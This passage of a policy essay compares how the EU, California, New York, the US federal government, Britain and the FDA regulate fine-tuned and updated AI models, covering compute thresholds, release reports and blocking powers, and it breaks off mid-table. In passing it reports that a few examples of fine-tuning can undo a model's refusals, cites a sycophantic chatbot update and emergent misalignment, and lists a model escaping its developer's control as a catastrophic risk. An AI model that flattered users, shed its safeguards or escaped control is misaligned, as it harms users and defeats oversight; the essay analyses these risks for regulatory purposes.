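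It is still unclear whether any of this has made models safer. Researchers and officials test Chinese models after release. In September 2025, the national computer emergency centre reported typical weaknesses that volunteers had found in AI products, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2025). A 2026 evaluation described in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology, a subject the official list hardly covers. But there appears to be no published comparison of filed and unfiled models, or of the same models before and after review. The CAC could make such a comparison from the test accounts and resubmissions it already receives. It publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many models fail at the first attempt.

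## The European Union's compute threshold for modified models

The duties of someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model in the European Union depend mainly on how much compute the fine-tuning used, and few developers use enough to take on additional ones. In China, by contrast, even a modest fine-tune can require a full government review.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models able to perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes a model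 has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A downstream developer who does not count as a provider has none of these duties.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but it has no test for when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

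A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original figure, so the Commission provides two substitutes.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Only that the original model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Only that it is some other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

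The substitute thresholds are usually lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the original model's actual training compute, because general-purpose models normally take more than 10²³ FLOP to train and systemic-risk models more than 10²⁵. An upstream developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore lowers the threshold for everyone who modifies its model.

A common approximation gives an idea of how high the bar is:

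**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
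- one-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000, or 100,000 with five passes through the data. Since the model has the same number of parameters in fine-tuning as in the original training, a developer could reach the threshold only by training on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

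Very large reinforcement learning runs could exceed the threshold. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that training after the pre-training stage may have taken 40% of the total compute used to train OpenAI's reasoning model o1. That would be two-thirds of the compute used for pre-training, so an outside company that did the same to someone else's pre-trained model would exceed the threshold. The Commission conceded in 2025 that few modifications might exceed it at the time, and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

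A modifier who becomes a provider has narrower duties than the original developer. The documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification and its data. This limit helps much less if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The evaluation probably cannot be limited to the modification, because users interact with the whole model.

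The threshold is an indication rather than a strict rule. In principle, a modifier who used little compute but removed important safeguards might have changed the systemic risk significantly. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

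It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises developers to keep track of their modifications in case they do. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the customer may not count as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI controls the weights on its service, which would favor treating OpenAI as the modifier, so a customer's fine-tuned copy might legally be another version of OpenAI's own model.

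### Whether compute is a sensible trigger

The European Commission wanted a test that is easy to apply, because so many developers have to work out whether the rules cover them. It also wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, and it argues that not every modification justifies giving the modifier a provider's duties. It expects that a modification above the threshold will probably have changed the model noticeably and used a lot of new data. For systemic-risk models, it also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of small and large models differently.

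These reasons apply better to documentation and copyright than to safety. Someone who trains on trillions of new tokens has a lot to document, but Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals with only ten examples. More training also does not reliably cause more damage. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety often recovered as training went on.

Compute is also a weak guide to how much a modification improves a model's abilities. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning and giving a model new tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Because fine-tuning uses so little compute compared with the original training, a developer could make a model much more capable, as well as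 less safe, while staying far below the threshold.

Williams and colleagues compare a range of possible triggers. All of those in this table have serious weaknesses.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and a developer can stop just below the limit |
| Amount of data | Fairly easy to measure | Misses small but harmful datasets |
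| Type of data, such as data on biological weapons | Targets some of the most dangerous fine-tuning | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safety features | A fairly good guide to some risks | Does not measure how far the change went |
| Improved abilities | Probably a good guide to some risks | Someone must test the modified model first |

The best argument for the Commission's choice is that crossing the threshold brings all of a provider's duties, including the copyright policy and the data summary, which would be unreasonable for a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model over a weekend. This is a reason to separate safety tests from the other duties, since a lower threshold could require only a short test.

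The guidelines don't count compute spent on evaluations and red teaming towards the threshold, so developers have no reason to test less to avoid becoming providers.

The final version also omits a safeguard that was in the April 2025 draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modification 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the draft would have covered the modifier. The final criterion probably does not, because the modification took less than a third of the compute of the original training. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the combined test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the rules by splitting the training among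 several firms.

### What providers must do before release

The one-third rule does not apply to an upstream developer's own updates. Under the April 2025 draft, a developer that modified its own model with more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have created a new model. The final version drops this provision (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). Anything a developer does to its model after starting the main pre-training run now counts as work on the same model, regardless of how much compute it uses or whether the model is already on sale.

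The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it has a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what a company must do before it releases a systemic-risk model:

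1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for how they could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk, using up-to-date model evaluations and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using risk tiers defined in advance and a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process.
5. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report covering the risks, the safeguards and any outside evaluations.

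The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It makes that decision itself, as OpenAI does under its own framework, although the AI Office receives the reasoning and can challenge it.

After release, the company runs lighter evaluations, some automated, at trigger points that it has defined and justified in advance. The trigger points can depend on time elapsed, compute used, development milestones or wider access to the model. The company must repeat the full process if the conditions that made the risks acceptable would no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products changes substantially. It must also update the Model Report as the risks evolve.

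Fine-tuning therefore does not automatically require a new full assessment. A provider that fine-tunes its own systemic-risk model must update its report if the change affects the reasoning in it. A downstream developer that becomes the provider of such a model must assess the model and, if the developer follows the Code, submit its own report. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have needed a new full assessment only if it undermined the company's case that systemic risks were acceptable. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it might not have noticed if the update did undermine that case. The lighter evaluations could help detect such a problem, but only if they cover the behaviour that changed.

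The required safety margin could also cover some fine-tuning by outsiders, because it has to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment and for people getting around safeguards. A company that publishes its weights knows that others can cheaply remove the model's refusals, so it would struggle to justify setting the margin on the assumption that the refusals will survive.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to add safeguards or recall a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it much riskier to skip the assessment, although the Commission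 describes its approach to enforcement as collaborative and staged.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's whole life, including to the provider's own updates. A provider can therefore release a heavily retrained version of one of these models in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

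### A broader trigger for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system is the finished product, which combines a model with an interface and other components. Providers of systems for these sensitive uses must manage risks, keep technical documentation and put each system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

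Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. As Hacker and Holweg explain, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose. The definition contains no compute threshold. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a system for ranking CVs and fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its own past hiring decisions. If the original assessment did not cover the fine-tuning and the system might no longer meet the requirements, the agency becomes the provider.

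A company can also become a provider without changing any weights. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to do a first screening of a few job candidates. The company takes on a provider's duties because it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even if people check the results by hand.

This approach matches the actual risk much more closely, but it covers only listed uses. Hacker and Holweg note that car insurance is not listed, so an insurer could fine-tune a chatbot on biased past decisions without triggering these rules.

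The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the EU's main test for modified models is the compute threshold, which ordinary fine-tuning falls far below.

### Who should carry the duty

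The Act and the guidelines do not settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads them as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But modifiers have no duty under the Act to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick therefore advises providers to include this duty in their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for any fines the modifier causes.

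Contracts work less well for open-weight models. A provider that restricts modification can lose the exemptions the Act gives to open-source models, although the Commission accepts proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

A few months before the one-third rule, Williams and colleagues considered how a law could assign responsibility more clearly. One option is to make upstream developers guard against harmful modifications. These developers could test how fine-tuning might raise the risks, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning on their own services, and build a margin for likely modifications into their safety cases. They could also block or separately check any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute. One advantage is that a regulator would deal with a few well-resourced companies, many of which already do some of this.

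Many of these measures would be impractical once the weights are public. They might also encourage upstream developers to ban useful fine-tuning or to watch their customers too closely. An upstream developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company from doing. Williams and colleagues suggest preventing this by assigning responsibility to whoever has economic control over the development. But if an independent downstream developer makes a model dangerous, the regulator still has no direct power to intervene.

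Direct duties on downstream developers would give it that power. Honest developers would also know what they had to do, but they may lack the access or information to find and fix a fault. If thousands of developers had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them or enough officials to read them properly.

Williams and colleagues sketch a narrower version. A downstream developer would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, a marked improvement on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The developer would have to register the model and show that the risk was acceptable, for example because the upstream developer's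 safety case still held.

Unlike the EU's threshold, this would catch people who deliberately remove safeguards. It would do less about accidental damage, which well-intentioned developers probably often fail to notice. Upstream developers could fix this by warning that any fine-tuning may weaken refusals. But then nearly everyone who modifies a model would have been warned, so the rule would no longer be narrow.

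Hacker, who studies law, and Holweg, who studies operations management, would share the work between both sides. They considered treating every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show otherwise, which fits the evidence that small changes can have large effects, but concluded that this would overburden small developers. They would instead keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who might be harmed by a modification and how. A modifier would become a provider if either the threshold or the review indicated a major change. Their article responds to the April 2025 draft, but the argument applies equally to the final rule.

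In their examples, well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, while hate speech or data with a known bias would not. News reports about named people would also raise a warning, because the model might invent accusations against those people. A scan like this takes far less work than a full evaluation.

However, the scan depends on the modifier predicting harm from the data and the intended use, and harmless-looking data can also damage a model. Hacker and Holweg use emergent misalignment to argue that small fine-tunes can be dangerous, but they would not require testing the model before release if the modification passes the scan. Their proposal would therefore miss much of this accidental damage.

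The other part of their proposal, comparative testing, deals with the problem better. The upstream developer tests the original model, the modifier repeats the same tests on the new version, and they examine the differences. The modifier is responsible for a fault that appears only in the new version, while the upstream developer is responsible for one that the original also has. The modifier also tests the model in its intended setting, which the original developer knows little about.

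Chance differences between runs could still lead to the wrong party being blamed, so both sides would have to repeat the tests, and they would also need the original model. OpenAI is already retiring older models, and once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer make the comparison. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models. Under a new law, an upstream developer that had not deposited its model could be presumed at fault unless it produced other evidence.

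They also expect liability to push modifiers towards testing. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. That person can be liable under the directive for deaths, injuries, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not for discrimination or defamation, which other laws cover.

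Williams and colleagues say that imposing liability only after harm has occurred has the advantage of leaving speculative risks unregulated, but they warn that victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless. The revised directive makes proof easier in some cases involving machine learning. It does not require a test before release, but a record of one could help a modifier defend against a claim.

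## Release rules for the largest models in the United States and Britain

California requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, including when they release a substantially modified version. New York and Illinois have largely followed its law. California's law does not give officials the European Commission's power to order a company to take a model off the market. Britain has no law of this kind and relies on companies to cooperate. In both countries, some politicians now want officials to have the power to stop a release, and so does at least one of the companies it would apply to.

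### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That total includes computation used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer does after the original training run.

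The law asks more of "large frontier developers", which ZwillGen, a law firm, describes as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
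| Safety framework | None | Write one, publish it and comply with it |

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the model must contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that encourages people to stop taking their medication, in separate conversations, would not normally qualify. If a future update made a model sycophantic, as ChatGPT's April 2025 update did, the developer could publish a complete report without mentioning the problem.

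SB 53 sets no minimum score, and no official has to approve the developer's report. The developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accurately described the bill as a transparency requirement in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, a company that releases one anyway breaks the law. But the company sets that limit itself and can loosen it later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General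 enforces the law through civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach as a way to learn. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. Carnegie wants California to go further by building up its capacity to evaluate models and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

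### When a modified model needs a new report

SB 53 applies to an update only if the model is "substantially modified," a phrase the law does not define. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Two companies could lawfully reach different answers about the same kind of update. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what definition they use.

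Leaving the definition to companies has some merit, because they know their models and could choose a trigger based on behaviour, such as a marked change in refusals on a short fixed test. But they could also choose a trigger that almost never applies. Carnegie lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the open choices in putting SB 53 into practice. If a framework only promises to report "significant" changes, outsiders would have no way to show that the company had skipped a report.

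An earlier California law, AB 2013, contains a clearer definition, though it was written for a different purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to document their training data, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that this duty applies again whenever they substantially modify a system. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. "Materially" is open to argument, but a company could not claim that fine-tuning never counts. As the law stands, a fine-tuned model in California might need new data documentation without needing a new safety report.

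SB 53 barely applies to people who fine-tune somebody else's model. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a frontier model. A company that downloads such a model and removes its refusals with a few hundred examples uses far less. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

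Fine-tuning through a provider's service is harder to classify. The provider has enough compute to count as a frontier developer, and it gives the customer access to a modified model. Publishing a report for each of thousands of customers' models would be absurd, but if the provider's framework excludes them all, no report will cover any that fine-tuning made dangerous.

### Two stricter bills

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. ZwillGen lists the provisions that SB 53 dropped: safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties based on the cost of computing. SB 1047 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable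 risk of causing or enabling critical harm, though that standard was vague.

It also had a threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on the duties of a developer. By the approximation used above for the EU threshold, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that level only after training on 50 trillion tokens:

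6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Hardly any downstream developer would have crossed that threshold. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have covered fine-tuned copies below it. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have remained a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would therefore have had a developer responsible for its risk. Developers of open-weight models objected strongly because they cannot control what other people do with a model after downloading it.

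In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. It requires much less of their developers, which makes the narrow scope easier to defend but doesn't address the danger he saw in smaller ones.

New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with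 15 days under SB 53, but they will still be able to publish a poor result and release the model.

OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Federal testing in 2026

The federal government has tested models mostly at the invitation of their developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the government did not intend to license models.

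Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the voluntary system had become a licensing system in practice.

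The US government completed the testing framework by its August deadline but has not published it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of cybersecurity assessments, run before a model's public release, that measure how well it can attack computer systems.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates for commitments they had made in a White House accord in September. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor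 model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December might report only after the company has released several more updates.

None of these measures clearly requires a second test after fine-tuning.

| Federal measure | Binding? | Must an updated or fine-tuned version undergo a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | No | Unclear, because the detailed rules are secret |
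| Export controls used against Anthropic | Yes | No public rule says when a retrained version needs a new decision |
| August hacking tests | No | Unclear for the same reason |
| Outside auditors | No | The published commitments do not mention updates |

The secret framework may well cover updates, since officials who worry about hacking would have good reason to retest a model after training that improved its coding. But customers who depend on the model cannot find out whether officials retested it, and neither can smaller developers trying to work out whether they need to contact the US government before an update.

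### Proposals for a power to block

The models withdrawn in June were Anthropic's, and that month the company asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Quartz reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development. At least one qualified independent evaluator would review the findings, and the companies would publish summaries. The government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

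The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so more models would qualify, but the financial conditions exclude nearly all downstream developers. A start-up that fine-tunes a huge open-weight model would apparently need no test, even if its version was more dangerous than the original. The proposal's value for the laboratories' own updates depends on whether those updates count as new deployments.

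By October, Anthropic had drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). These thresholds closely resemble those already in California's SB 53, although that law also counts serious injuries. Critics quoted in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating an acceptable body count. Neely replies that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable. Neely is more concerned that a regulated company tends to set requirements it can meet, and expects the definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the thresholds.

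If a judge read "imminent" strictly, the government could rarely block a model before release, when a block would be most useful. A model on a company's servers may not endanger anyone until its release, and even then a malicious user may need months of work to cause harm. Anthropic had not published the full draft when Neely wrote, so the text may deal with this problem.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, including code, training data and weights. Developers that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

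The bill would make the test compulsory but set no pass mark. The department would report its findings to the developer and recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. Until Congress acted on that recommendation, a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could apparently still release the model. The bill would therefore do a lot to ensure that tests happen but less to raise s, the chance in the net-benefit formula that a failed test stops a release.

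A more recent Senate draft, which Stan described in September 2026, combines a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. It would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's June proposal would leave state rules in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict as the company's plan. California's SB 53 requires a report on some fine-tuned models, so if a federal law replaced it and covered only new models, updates would get less scrutiny than they do now.

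### Britain's missing powers

Britain has one of the world's best-regarded testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and companies may show less to a body that can block their products. This is a reason to make different organisations responsible for testing and blocking, or to make access compulsory.

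In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan had to answer a written question about what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model if the institute found a serious risk that the model would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same problem in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so it may not see a model before release, and a company may not act when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

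The committee lists ten gaps and makes recommendations for each. Three bear directly on a release gate: Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee is right to treat these as separate problems. A duty to produce evidence achieves little if nobody can act when the evidence is bad, and a minister who could stop a release but had no agreed level of acceptable risk would have to set one under pressure. Other gaps concern independent verification of companies' claims and special safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

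| Proposal | Evidence required before release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The company's own tests, with an independent review | The federal government |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Participation in federal testing | The law itself, if the developer does not take part |
| Commons committee, 2026 | Evidence that the model is safe | The government, accountable to Parliament |

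MPs also suggest a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This might be the most useful idea for fine-tuned models, because it does not need a compute threshold. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot for patients would have to consider whether the training had damaged the chatbot, however little compute the company used. The duty would apply only if the law counted that company as a developer. In its summary, the committee concentrates on frontier models and does not address fine-tuning.

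### Cost, delay, capacity and politics

In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker attacked opponents' common argument that it is too early for new rules in Britain, saying that "wait and see" had produced only partial, piecemeal and voluntary action while people were already suffering harm (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate, Harper (2026), a Conservative peer, opposed creating a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties to support growth.

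Existing regulators are well placed to judge a fine-tuned model in their own field. A medicines regulator, for example, knows much more about patients than an AI regulator would. But several regulators would examine the same base model for the same weaknesses. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that one regulator for the underlying models could reduce the total burden, for instance by asking the companies that build them to make their safeguards harder to bypass. This would save work on faults in the base model, but less on faults introduced by fine-tuning, since somebody would still have to test each changed model.

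Delay is a more serious objection for updates than for new models. If OpenAI had waited 30 days for officials to review each of its five major GPT-4o updates, the updates would have spent about 150 days in review. Repairs would also have to wait, and delaying a rollback like the one in April 2025 by a month would make users less safe. A sensible rule would let a company return to an approved version at once, and release urgent fixes after a short test, with a full test later. Officials could also run their tests alongside the company's own, in which case a 30-day review might add little or no delay.

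Governments may not have enough people to do any of this well. The Commons committee says that AI safety cannot be managed unless the government assembles the right skills, and the laboratories want the same specialists. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Anthropic's plan would reduce the load on officials by relying on independent evaluators. But an evaluator chosen and paid by the company it reviews has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak review.

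The hardest objection to answer is that politicians could misuse the power. Quartz traces the tension between Anthropic and the Trump administration to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the government put it on a national security blacklist. This does not show that the withdrawal of its models in June was a reprisal, but secret rules make it hard for a company to prove unfair treatment or for officials to prove they had good grounds. The effects also reach other countries. In July, another Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", and Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) connects the warning to recent American restrictions.

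This danger would exist even without a blocking law, because the Commerce Department acted under existing export controls. A law could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic's October draft would require the department to persuade a judge, which protects companies better than letting an official issue the order. The department would then need test results for the version about to go on sale, because the company could fairly argue that results from an earlier version concerned a different model.

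The same problem arises after a block, because a company might retrain the blocked model for a week and present the result as a new one. An order blocking a model therefore has to cover modified versions until someone has tested them. It also has to state what test result would lift it, or a company that has repaired its model will have no way to get it released.

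## Advance approval of model changes in medical devices

American officials can block an unsafe medical device, although they have little legal power to block an unsafe language model. Companies generally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell AI software that reads scans or monitors patients. They also want to retrain that software as new data arrive, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission. Reviewing every such change would delay better models by months, but if companies could retrain freely, hospitals would soon be using models the FDA had not reviewed.

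The FDA proposed a compromise in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without seeking authorisation again.

### What a plan contains

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* lets the FDA approve a plan for changing a device if the device is safe and effective without the changes. This appears to rule out selling a weak product on a promise to fix it later. The FDA may also set performance requirements for changed versions and require notices if a changed device does not work as intended.

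The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same basic procedure. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA advises companies to include only a few specific changes that they can test.
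- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users. It sets the pass marks before the company has any results.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different hospitals. The company should compare each new version with both the original and the latest previous one, which helps catch a gradual decline over several updates. If the new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. As written, this procedure leaves less room for repeated attempts than Microsoft's check or China's filing process.

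The guidance is not binding, but companies must follow the underlying law. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

The guidance includes hypothetical examples of changes inside and outside a plan.

| Device | What the company does | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
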